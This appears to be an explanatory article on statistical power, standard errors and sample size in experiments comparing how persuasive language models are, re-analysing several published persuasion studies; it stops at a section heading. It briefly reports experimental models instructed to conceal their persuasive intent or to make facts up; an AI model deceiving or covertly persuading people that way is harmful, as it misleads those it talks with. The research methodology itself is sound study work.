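# Statistical power and sample size in comparisons of how persuasive language models are

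## What a persuasion experiment measures and what statistical power means

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people's opinions move after they read a message from a large language model or talk with one. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. It depends on how many people take part, how much their answers vary and how large the difference is. A few dozen participants per group are often enough to show that a current model persuades people at all. Showing that one model is slightly more persuasive than another can take thousands per group, and most questions about AI persuasion involve small differences like this.

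Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study with 76,977 responses, give several reasons to compare how persuasive models are. If persuasiveness rises quickly as models get larger, whoever controls the largest models gains an advantage. If post-training (any training after a model's initial training on text) can make a model much more persuasive, then a small free model running on a laptop might be persuasive enough, and the worry shifts to a much wider set of people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on the study, argues in *How do AI models persuade?* that safeguards should rest on evidence about which of these mechanisms matter, although it sees little sign so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large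 Language Models*, compare seven models from four companies and want developers and policymakers to agree on standards for monitoring them. Each of these concerns requires a comparison between models, because showing that one model changes minds would not settle it.

### One participant from start to finish

Anna, an invented participant, signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She reads a proposal that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. She then answers three questions used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each on a scale from 0 to 100: how strongly she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Anna answers 40, 55 and 50. The researchers reverse the second answer, turning 55 into 45, so that a higher number always means more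 support. They then average the three numbers, which gives Anna a starting score of 45.

Software now assigns her at random to one of the experiment's conditions, called arms. One arm might talk with model A, another with model B, and a third forms the control group, which receives no persuasion on the issue. The control group's activity varies between studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The control group in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants, talked with a chatbot about travel. Most control participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments watched a video unrelated to politics.

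Anna is assigned to model A's arm. The model's instructions name the position it should argue for and tell it not to reveal that it is trying to persuade her. They chat for two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from her and one reply. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, the median was six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards she answers the same three questions with 52, 40 and 56, which average 56 after the reversal.

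Anna moved 11 points, but model A may not have caused the whole change. People's answers shift a little when they answer the same question twice or have had fifteen minutes to think, and nobody can know what Anna would have said after a chat about travel. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance before treatment. The control group's average final answer therefore shows roughly where model A's group would have ended up, on average, without the persuasion. The persuasive effect is the difference in mean attitude after treatment between the people exposed to a model and the control group.

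The usual unit is the percentage point (pp), which can mean either one point on a 0–100 attitude scale or one respondent in a hundred. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists five-point, seven-point, 101-point and yes-or-no outcomes among seven studies. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale and then recoded each answer as support or no support. Their finding that Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for an immigration policy by 22.4 pp therefore means about 22 more supporters per hundred people. Someone who goes from indifferent to mildly favourable counts as a new supporter in their results, but the same change might be ten points on a 0–100 scale. Comparing the two kinds of number directly would make Chen and colleagues' models look far more persuasive than models tested on a 0–100 scale because of how the answers were counted.

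### Estimates and their uncertainty

Suppose 1,350 people take part in Anna's experiment, 450 in each arm. These numbers are invented but fairly close to those in real studies.

| Arm | People | Mean before | Mean after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 450 | 50.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Model A | 450 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 9.0 pp |
| Model B | 450 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 7.5 pp |

The estimated difference between two arms is a contrast. Here the contrast between model A and model B is 1.5 pp.

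If the researchers ran the whole thing again with 1,350 new people, they would get somewhat different numbers, because different people would turn up and chance would sort them differently. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For a difference between two arms of *n* people each, it is

standard error = *s* × √(2/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread out within an arm.

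The final answers in this experiment have a standard deviation of 25 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 pp. Most of that spread existed before the conversations began. People who opposed the policy at the start mostly still oppose it at the end, whichever model they talked to. Because the researchers recorded everyone's initial answer, they can adjust for these differences with a regression, a formula that predicts each person's final answer from the first one. They then compare how far each arm ends up above or below the prediction. The residual standard deviation is the spread in final attitudes that remains after adjusting for what the researchers measured before treatment.

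How much this adjustment helps depends on how well the first answer predicts the last. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each extra point of initial support was associated with 0.79 of a point more support at the end. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) also reports that initial attitudes strongly predicted later ones in all four groups. If the correlation between the two answers in the invented data is 0.8, the residual standard deviation is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15 points, and the standard error drops to 15 × √(2/450), or 1.0 pp. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise without changing the true effect.

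A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For model A's persuasive effect, the interval is 7.0 to 11.0 pp. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The p-value is the probability that chance would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. That probability is practically zero for model A against the control group and about 13% for model A against model B (p = 0.13). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. People often misread a p-value of 0.13 as a 13% chance that the two models are equally persuasive.

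The interval for the contrast runs from −0.5 to 3.5 pp. The data are compatible with the two models being equally persuasive, and just as compatible with model A being 3 pp better, which would be about a third of its total effect. This experiment therefore doesn't justify reporting "no difference between A and B".

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate how likely an experiment is to detect a difference of a given size. With a standard error of 1.0 pp, a contrast has to reach 1.96 pp in either direction to count as significant. Suppose model A really is 1.5 pp more persuasive than model B. Estimates from repeated experiments would scatter around 1.5 pp, and only about 32% of them would be significant. That percentage is the experiment's power to detect a true difference of 1.5 pp.

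Power rises with the true difference. It is about 52% if the difference is 2 pp and 80% if it is 2.8 pp. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%, so here it is 2.8 pp. At 80% power, it equals about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to pass it. The design will sometimes detect a smaller difference and will miss a difference of exactly this size one time in five, so the word "minimum" is slightly misleading.

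The same experiment has far more people than it needs to compare a model with the control group. If each arm had 50 people instead of 450, the standard error would triple to 3.0 pp, but a true effect of 9 pp would still be statistically significant about 85% of the time. The minimum detectable difference between model A and model B, however, would be 8.4 pp, which is larger than model B's entire effect. The next section reverses this arithmetic to calculate how many people are needed to detect a given difference.

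### Three questions that need different amounts of data

Persuasion experiments can address three different questions: whether a model persuades, whether model A persuades more than model B, and whether the gap between A and B depends on factors such as the prompt (the instructions the model receives) or the issue under discussion. Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another.

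To apply the last question to the invented data, suppose that half of each model's participants were assigned a version told simply to persuade (the plain prompt), and the other half a version told to rely on facts and evidence (the information prompt). Model A's group averages 58 with the plain prompt and 62 with the information prompt. Model B's averages are 58 and 59. The gap between the models is 0 pp with the plain prompt and 3 pp with the information prompt.

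| Question | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does model A persuade? | 9.0 pp | 1.0 | 7.0 to 11.0 | < 0.001 | 2.8 pp |
| Does A persuade more than B? | 1.5 pp | 1.0 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.13 | 2.8 pp |
| Does the gap depend on the prompt? | 3.0 pp | 2.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 | 0.13 | 5.6 pp |

Testing whether model A is more persuasive than model B uses the same number of people as testing whether A persuades at all, and the standard error is the same. But two models that both persuade will usually differ from each other by much less than either differs from no message, so the difference is harder to detect. Testing whether the difference between the models depends on the prompt is harder still, because the estimate is a difference between two differences, built from four groups of 225, and the standard error doubles.

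A significant gap under one prompt and a non-significant gap under another do not show that the two gaps differ. Tested separately, the gap between the models is significant under the information prompt (3 pp, p = 0.03) but not under the plain prompt, which might suggest that model A is better only when it argues from facts. But the direct test of whether the gaps differ, in the bottom row, gives p = 0.13. It is the same mistake to conclude that one model is more persuasive than another because the first beats the control group significantly and the second just fails to.

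Even large real experiments have the same problem, with human persuaders as well as models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had elite competitive debaters try to persuade people, then coached 43 of them and had them try again, with over 1,000 conversations each time. The debaters were clearly persuasive, by 8.3 pp against the control group before coaching and 9.7 pp after it. The direct estimate of the gain from coaching was 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it remained unclear whether the coaching had helped.

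The effect of a prompt can also be large enough to detect. In their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, Chen and colleagues gave each model either a plain prompt or an information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 by 1.4 pp with the plain prompt and by 6.5 pp with the information prompt, mostly because GPT-4.1 did much worse when instructed to rely on facts. This 5.1 pp change in the gap has a standard error of about 2.4 pp if the four published estimates are treated as independent, so it is statistically significant, but only narrowly. If anything, assuming independence overstates the uncertainty, because the estimates share a control group. However, this pair was chosen here from several because its change is large, which makes the result somewhat less convincing. The second experiment found a change in the same direction, though with wider standard errors. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet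 4.5 by 3.0 pp with the plain prompt and trailed it by 9.3 pp with the information prompt.

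## How many participants a small difference requires

To detect a difference half as large, an experiment needs four times as many people. This follows from two results in the previous section. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true difference δ must equal about 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error of a difference between two arms of *n* people each is *s* × √(2/*n*). Together they give

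δ = 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 15.7 × *s*²/δ²

Here *s* is the residual standard deviation. In the invented experiment, *s* was 15 points and the minimum detectable difference was 2.8 pp. With those numbers, the formula gives 450 people per arm, which is how many the experiment had.

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded 15.7 up to 16 and suggested that statisticians at drug companies memorise the resulting formula for meetings where they have no computer. The 16 becomes 21 for 90% power and 26 for 95% power.

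The table applies the unrounded formula to differences on a 0–100 attitude scale. The last row repeats the 1 pp calculation with a standard deviation of 27, roughly the value when researchers don't adjust for initial attitudes.

| Difference between two models | Standard deviation | People per arm | People for 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 15 | 35 | 700 |
| 5 pp | 15 | 140 | 2,800 |
| 3 pp | 15 | 390 | 7,800 |
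| 2 pp | 15 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 1 pp | 15 | 3,500 | 70,000 |
| 0.5 pp | 15 | 14,000 | 280,000 |
| 1 pp | 27 | 11,400 | 228,000 |

A current model's whole persuasive effect is about 10 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point difference between two models requires a hundred times as many participants as detecting a 10-point difference.

Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between models in a comparison of twenty takes about 70,000 participants, nearly as many as the 76,977 in all three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues combined. That sample gives 80% power for each pair of models considered separately. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and correcting for 190 tests would require even more participants. The formula also does not account for differences in persuasiveness between messages from the same model. If the experiment uses only a few messages, adding participants does not average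 out those differences.

### The standard deviation matters as much as the difference

The formula squares both *s* and δ, so a plan that assumes too small a standard deviation can recruit far too few participants. A recent experiment suggests a realistic value. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies, and varied only the notice people saw about the chatbot. A notice revealing its persuasive instructions reduced attitude change by 6.8 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, compared with no notice. This implies that final attitudes had a standard deviation of about 27 points.

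The confidence interval around the 6.8 points, from 4.4 to 9.2, implies a residual standard deviation of about 19.5 after adjustment. That is much lower than 27, but detecting a difference of 1 pp would still require about 6,000 people per arm, compared with 3,500 for *s* = 15. The rows for *s* = 15 therefore assume that initial attitudes predict final ones very well. With about 500 people per arm, this experiment could reliably detect differences of around 3.5 points, so it was large enough to detect an effect of 6.8.

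Yes-or-no outcomes are even noisier. If *p* is the proportion of people who support a policy, Lehr substitutes *p*(1 − *p*) for *s*². When half of people support the policy, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and detecting a difference of 1 pp takes about 39,000 people per arm. Chen and colleagues recoded a five-point scale into support or no support, which adds this kind of noise, although adjusting for initial answers removes some of it.

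### Why the control group cancels out

Papers often present each model's persuasive effect with a confidence interval, and readers compare the intervals to see which models differ. This is misleading, because every one of those effects depends on the same control group. Subtracting model B's effect from model A's removes the control mean:

(A − control) − (B − control) = A − B

If the control group scores 1 point too low by chance, both models look 1 point more persuasive than they are, and the gap between them doesn't change. Uncertainty about the control group therefore belongs in the interval around each model's persuasive effect, but not in the interval around the difference between the models.

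Suppose that 1,000 people talk with model A and another 1,000 with model B, and that the residual standard deviation is 15. The estimated persuasive effects are again 9.0 and 7.5 pp. The table shows the 95% intervals for three sizes of control group.

| People in control group | A against control | B against control | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.9 to 11.1 pp | 5.4 to 9.6 pp | 0.2 to 2.8 pp |
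| 1,000 | 7.7 to 10.3 pp | 6.2 to 8.8 pp | 0.2 to 2.8 pp |
| 10,000 | 8.0 to 10.0 pp | 6.5 to 8.5 pp | 0.2 to 2.8 pp |

The two models' intervals against control overlap in every row, and heavily so with the smallest control group. But the contrast between the models is 1.5 pp in every row, with the same interval and a p-value of 0.025. Someone who looked only at the first two intervals would probably conclude that the models are equally persuasive, even though the difference is significant when they are compared directly.

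A related mistake is to calculate the contrast's standard error as if the two persuasive effects were independent. With 1,000 people in the control group, each effect has a standard error of 0.67 pp, and treating them as independent gives the contrast a standard error of 0.95 pp and a p-value of 0.11. The correct standard error is 0.67 pp, because only the two model arms contribute to it.

Two estimates can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap and they don't share a control group. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives an example with two separate estimates of 10 and 22, each with a standard error of 4. Their intervals run from 2 to 18 and from 14 to 30, but the difference of 12 is statistically significant because its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, which is less than the sum of the two standard errors, 8. With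 a shared control group, the intervals can overlap even more when the difference is significant.

Researchers who only want to compare models could leave out the control group and put those participants into the model arms. In a similar design by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people in the "control" arm talked with the same persuasive chatbot as everyone else but saw no notice. Comparing the arms shows the effect of the notices but not how persuasive the chatbot was, because the 12.6-point shift in the "control" arm is only a before-and-after change.

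### Differences between differences

Testing whether model A's lead over model B depends on the prompt requires even more participants. Statisticians call the difference between A's lead under one prompt and its lead under another an interaction, and they call A's average lead a main effect. As in the previous section's example, the interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

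Interactions are also usually smaller than main effects, which further increases the number of participants needed. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, supposes that an interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its estimate also has twice the standard error, so it lies only a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Making up that factor of four takes 4², or 16, times as many participants.

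Suppose model A leads model B by 2.5 pp when both use an information prompt and by 1.5 pp when both use a plain prompt. The average lead is 2 pp, and detecting it takes about 880 people per model, or 1,770 in total. The interaction is 1 pp, and detecting it takes about 7,100 people in each of the four groups, or 28,000 in total. With only 1,770 people, a test of the interaction would have about 10% power. In Gelman's simulation of that situation, the statistically significant estimates were on average more than three times the true value.

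The factor of 16 holds only if the groups are equal in size and have similar spreads, and the main effect is the average over both prompts. If the main effect is instead the gap under one prompt, that gap is harder to estimate than the average, and the interaction's standard error is only about 1.4 times as large as the gap's. In a 2023 post, Gelman adds that the factor concerns statistical power and doesn't generally carry over to Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior expectations.

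The most contestable assumption is that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which implies that the effect is fairly stable across groups. When readers of the original post asked where this assumption came from, Gelman replied that it was a useful starting point and that the factor of 16 held only for that case. If model A led by 3 pp with one prompt and 1 pp with the other, the interaction would be as large as the average lead, and the factor would fall to 4. If A led by 4 pp with one prompt and not at all with the other, detecting the interaction would take no more people than detecting the main effect.

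Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-4.1 in Chen and colleagues' first experiment was closer to these last cases, because it changed by 5.1 pp between prompts, more than its average of about 4 pp. The factor for a pattern like that would be about 2.4. But large interactions attract more attention afterwards, so it would be optimistic to plan a new study around one.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose a first study has 80% power to detect an effect in a single setting, and a second study tests whether changing the setting eliminates that effect. With the same number of people per group, the second study has only 51% power. If the change of setting removes 70% of the effect instead of all of it, the second study needs four times as many people per group to reach 80% power. It also has four groups instead of two, so if the first study had 100 people,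 the second needs 800.

This problem is easy to overlook in designs with two factors, because the same participants are used for every test. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to evaluate political outreach, varying whether it came from a human or an AI and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. They preregistered the prediction that persuasive intent would count against an AI more than against a human. With 450 people in each of the four groups, a sample from one country has 80% power to detect main effects of about 0.13 standard deviations, before any adjustment. The predicted interaction would have to be about 0.26 standard deviations to be detected with the same power.

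### A power analysis for a specific comparison

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, planned their experiment around a difference between two of its four arms. They recruited Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing, and had GPT-4.1 try to talk each person out of it over three rounds. Before the conversation, one arm saw nothing about the model's politics and another saw an even-handed note about bias. The other two saw either a light or a heavy warning that ChatGPT favoured the party they opposed. The heavy warning added details about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

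The researchers wanted 90% power to detect a difference of *d* = 0.15, where *d* is the difference divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Judging from their pilot study, a warning with an effect this large would remove about a quarter of the model's persuasive impact. They called this their smallest effect of interest, the size below which a difference would not matter for the question asked, and acknowledged having no scientific justification for the number. Choosing such a threshold always involves some judgement, but stating it lets readers see how small a difference the study was designed to detect.

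They also assumed that initial beliefs and other background variables would explain half of the variation in final beliefs. Lehr's multiplier for 90% power then gives 21 × 0.5/0.15², or about 470 people per arm. They aimed for 500 based on their own simulations. Without adjusting for these variables, they would have needed about 930.

The study had 2,144 participants, about 536 per arm, but its regression explained only 15.6% of the variation in final beliefs. This may be because everyone in the sample had at least moderately agreed with a misconception, which left little variation in initial beliefs to predict final beliefs from. The standard errors were about 0.056 standard deviations, whereas the plan implied about 0.045. Power to detect *d* = 0.15 was therefore about 76% instead of 90%, and reaching 90% would have taken nearly 800 people per arm.

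The heavy warning left people 0.22 standard deviations closer to their misconception than no warning did, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The light warning's effect was 0.18. Both warnings differ significantly from no warning, but their effects differ by only 0.05, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.16. If the true difference is that small, detecting it would take about 5,700 people per arm.

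This study also shows, in real data, that the baseline cancels out when two warnings are compared. When the baseline is the even-handed note instead of no information, the heavy warning's effect falls from 0.223 to 0.206 and the light warning's from 0.175 to 0.158, but the gap between them stays at 0.048.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested whether the heavy warning affected Democrats and Republicans differently. The estimated effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). If the two parties were equally represented, the comparison had 80% power only for differences of about 0.31 standard deviations or larger, which is more than the warning's overall effect. This result is therefore weak evidence that the warning works equally well on both parties.

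### Power for an overall test is not power for each pair

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, studied a question closer to the model comparisons in the table above. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in three stages and tested its persuasiveness after each. The first stage used text from conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model from refusing requests for persuasive writing. The second used persuasive arguments. The third used preference optimisation, which trained the model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that had changed people's minds more. Another group of participants read texts by GPT-4, and a further group read a neutral statement of each issue.

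The sample size was based on an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In that experiment, when GPT-4 knew personal details about the people it was trying to persuade, it had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than human debaters did. This result was converted to *d* = 0.33, and then to *f* = 0.16 for an overall F-test, which tests whether all the group means could be equal. Here *f* is the standard deviation of the true group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. Detecting an effect of this size with 95% power required 731 people in total, or about 146 per group.

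That 95% is the probability that the overall test, which uses all 731 people, detects that the five groups are not all alike. It does not apply to a comparison between two successive training stages, which uses only 292 people. By the same sample-size formula, 146 people per group give 80% power to detect a pairwise difference of 2.8 × √(2/146), or about 0.33 standard deviations before covariate adjustment. With a residual standard deviation of 15 points on a 0–100 scale, that would be about 5 pp.

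Converting *d* to *f* adds to the confusion, because halving *d* gives the right *f* for two groups, but five groups can produce the same *f* in many ways. An *f* of 0.16 could mean that two groups lie 0.33 standard deviations above the other three, or that one group lies 0.4 above the other four. If the highest and lowest groups differ by 0.33 and the other three are halfway between them, *f* is only about 0.10. There was also little reason to expect one more training stage to add as much persuasiveness as GPT-4 had gained over human debaters by using personal information.

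Two other 2026 studies used overall tests to plan even smaller groups. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), on persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, gives a minimum of about 70 people per group. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), on whether talking with a model shifts people's values, had 50 per group. The next table compares the four plans. Its last column ignores covariates, and adjusting for them well would improve every figure there.

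| Study | Planned people per group | Target of the power analysis | Pairwise difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 500 | One pair, *d* = 0.15, 90% power | 0.18 SD |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | 146 | Five groups, *f* = 0.16, 95% power | 0.33 SD |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | 70 | Four groups, *f* = 0.20, 80% power | 0.47 SD |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | 50 | Four groups, *f* = 0.25, 85% power | 0.56 SD |

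Only the first of these plans is based on the comparison the researchers mainly wanted to make. *Deflecting the Value Compass* does report a minimum detectable effect beside every non-significant result, so readers can see how large an effect the study might have missed.

Dalmiere and colleagues had a final sample of 835 participants, with 156 to 176 per group. Each person read texts on ten political issues, and the researchers averaged that person's changes in attitude. The overall test was significant (p < 0.001). Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation raised it only from 0.178 to 0.185, or 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.81), and the researchers conclude in the abstract that this stage provided no additional benefit.

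The data don't support a strong conclusion about whether preference optimisation, the last training stage, changed how persuasive the model was. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval for its contribution of about −0.05 to 0.06 on the study's scale. Before that stage, the model's persuasive effect was 0.12 relative to the neutral text, so preference optimisation could have removed more than a third of the effect or increased it by about half. Adjusting for initial attitudes hardly narrows this range, because the outcome is already the change in attitude and initial attitudes predicted very little of the remaining variation.

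Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a non-significant difference does not establish equivalence. Their final sample gave them 80% power only if preference optimisation increased the persuasive effect by about 60% or more. The largest gain from post-training that Hackenburg and colleagues report is 51%, so Dalmiere and colleagues' study could easily have missed a gain that large. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 6,700 people per group.

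## What the largest study could and could not resolve

The smallest difference that Hackenburg and colleagues could reliably detect depended on how many conversations each comparison could use. It was 0.3 percentage points when they tested whether telling a model about the person it is talking to makes it more persuasive, but about 2.5 points for some pairs of small models.

### Three experiments with several comparisons in each

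The researchers ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants followed the same steps as Anna in the first section, and most talked with a model that tried to persuade them. In study 1, participants then had a second conversation, always with GPT-4o, on a wider set of issues.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 29,560 | 27,605 | 19,812 |
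| Control group | 5,907 | 1,415 | 1,052 |
| Persuasive conversations | 22,149, plus 25,650 second conversations | 26,190 | 17,834 |
| Models | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Issues | 10, then 697 | 697 | 697 |
| Main question | Model size | Training for persuasion | The most advanced models of early 2025 |

Software assigned the model, the prompt and personalisation separately. A personalised model received the person's initial score and written reasons for it, and in the later studies also details such as age, education and party. One of the eight prompts told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others each described a strategy, such as giving facts and evidence or telling stories. Studies 2 and 3 also randomised whether the model had extra training or assistance to make it more persuasive.

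One conversation therefore counts in several comparisons. If someone in study 3 talks with a personalised GPT-4.5 that tells stories, that person's final answer counts towards the estimated effects of the model, the prompt and personalisation. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Across all three studies, about 45,900 conversations were personalised and about as many were not. Splitting the conversations by prompt gives eight groups, and splitting them by model gives more.

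Study 1 also divided its participants unevenly among models. Software first drew a size category and then a model within it. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, was the only model in the top category and received 30% of the conversations, while the three smallest models shared 10%. In the table, the number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Llama models come from Meta and Qwen models from Alibaba.

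| Model in study 1 | People | Persuasive effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,382 | 8.70 pp | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B-chat | 1,071 | 8.68 pp | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6,686 | 8.43 pp | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,090 | 7.95 pp | 0.59 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B-chat | 1,173 | 7.73 pp | 0.52 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 1,149 | 7.35 pp | 0.55 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 1,104 | 6.26 pp | 0.58 |
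| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1,138 | 5.44 pp | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,107 | 5.24 pp | 0.53 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1,138 | 4.89 pp | 0.51 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 756 | 3.07 pp | 0.62 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 692 | 1.68 pp | 0.59 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 663 | 1.24 pp | 0.64 |

This allocation is better suited to studying the overall trend with model size than to comparing neighbouring models in the table. The minimum detectable difference between two models with about 1,100 people each is about 2 pp, and for two of the smallest models it is about 2.5 pp. Even for the two models with the largest groups, Llama 405B and GPT-4o, it is unclear which is more persuasive. Llama 405B did 0.27 pp better, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.0 pp.

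Two Qwen models of the same size, 72B and 72B-chat, do differ clearly. Alibaba had post-trained the chat version, whereas the researchers gave the plain version their own basic training for conversation. The chat version was 2.4 pp more persuasive, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.9 pp.

### How much people's answers varied

The published results reveal the residual standard deviation. In study 3, 2,686 people talked with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 2,625 with GPT-4.5, both without extra persuasion training. GPT-4o was about 1.25 pp more persuasive (p = 0.004), and the standard error was 0.44. When two arms differ in size, the formula from the first section becomes

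standard error = *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Solving it for *s* gives 0.44/√(1/2,686 + 1/2,625), or about 16 points.

The pooled results imply almost the same *s*. The interval for personalisation runs from 0.22 to 0.64 pp, so the standard error is 0.42/3.92, or about 0.11. With 45,900 conversations on each side, *s* is about 16. The information prompt had about 10,000 conversations and an interval from 1.84 to 2.75 pp, which also implies roughly 16. In individual studies, *s* ranges from about 15 to just under 18.

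The main table in the previous section uses *s* = 15, which is slightly too low. With *s* = 16, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 4,000 people per arm instead of 3,500.

The control group's answers varied much less than other participants' answers. Comparing the March version of GPT-4o with the 1,052 control participants gives a standard error of 0.43, but it would have been 0.58 if the control group had varied as much as everyone else. This implies that the control group's residual standard deviation was only about 10 points. That makes sense, because people who have just chatted about dogs or e-books mostly repeat their first answers, whereas a persuasive conversation moves some people a long way and others hardly at all.

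This matters for planning because someone who estimated *s* by asking people the same questions twice, with no persuasion in between, might get 10 and recruit only about 40% of the participants needed to compare two models. It also explains why a fairly small control group was enough. With 1,052 people in that group, the researchers could measure GPT-4o's whole effect about as precisely as its lead over GPT-4.5, even though the GPT-4.5 arm had 2,625 people.

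The next table gives the minimum detectable difference for each main result, calculated as 2.8 times its standard error. Reward modelling and fine-tuning, both explained below, are two ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Comparison | Conversations per side | Estimate | 95% interval | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or not, all studies | 45,900 | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 | 0.3 pp |
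| Information or plain prompt, all studies | 10,000 | 2.29 pp | 1.84 to 2.75 | 0.65 pp |
| Reward modelling, Llama models, study 2 | 9,700 | 2.32 pp | 1.89 to 2.75 | 0.6 pp |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models, study 2 | 9,700 | 0.26 pp | −0.17 to 0.69 | 0.6 pp |
| Reward modelling, developers' models, study 2 | 2,000 | −0.08 pp | −1.05 to 0.88 | 1.4 pp |
| Reward modelling, developers' models, study 3 | 8,900 | 0.80 pp | 0.33 to 1.26 | 0.7 pp |
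| GPT-4o (March) or GPT-4.5, study 3 | 2,650 | 1.26 pp | 0.40 to 2.12 | 1.2 pp |
| GPT-4o (March) or Grok-3, study 3 | 2,686 and 974 | 2.72 pp | 1.57 to 3.88 | 1.7 pp |

### Differences between the most advanced models

Study 3 compared two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The minimum detectable difference was 1.2 pp, about a tenth of the March GPT-4o's persuasive effect of about 11.8 pp. The study would usually have failed to detect a 5% difference in persuasive effect (about 0.6 pp) between two of these models.

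GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than GPT-4.5, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The interval of 0.40 to 2.12 pp includes both a trivial advantage and one of nearly a fifth. Grok-3 had fewer than half as many participants as the other models, and the study did not resolve whether it was more persuasive than the August version of GPT-4o. The estimate favours Grok-3 by 0.4 pp, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 1.6 pp.

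The largest difference was between the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues report it as 3.50 pp and attribute it to OpenAI's post-training, since they treat the two versions as equal in scale. But that figure includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own reward modelling, which helped the newer version more. Without those conversations, the difference is 3.15 pp, with an interval from 2.32 to 3.99. This is a better estimate of the effect of OpenAI's changes, and it is still more than twice the study's minimum detectable difference.

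Comparisons across studies are less reliable, because participants were not randomly assigned to studies and the issues changed. The August version of GPT-4o scored between 8.4 and 8.6 pp in all three studies, which is some evidence that their results are comparable. But Llama 405B fell from 8.70 pp in study 1 to 7.64 pp in study 2, a larger difference than chance alone would usually produce (p ≈ 0.03).

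The analysis of model size gives a second figure for Llama 405B in study 2, 8.10 pp. The sample sizes show that this figure includes 2,801 extra conversations, all of which used either the information prompt or a version that told the model to make facts up. The 7.64 pp figure is fairer for comparing Llama 405B with models that used all eight prompts.

### Which prompts worked, and how consistently

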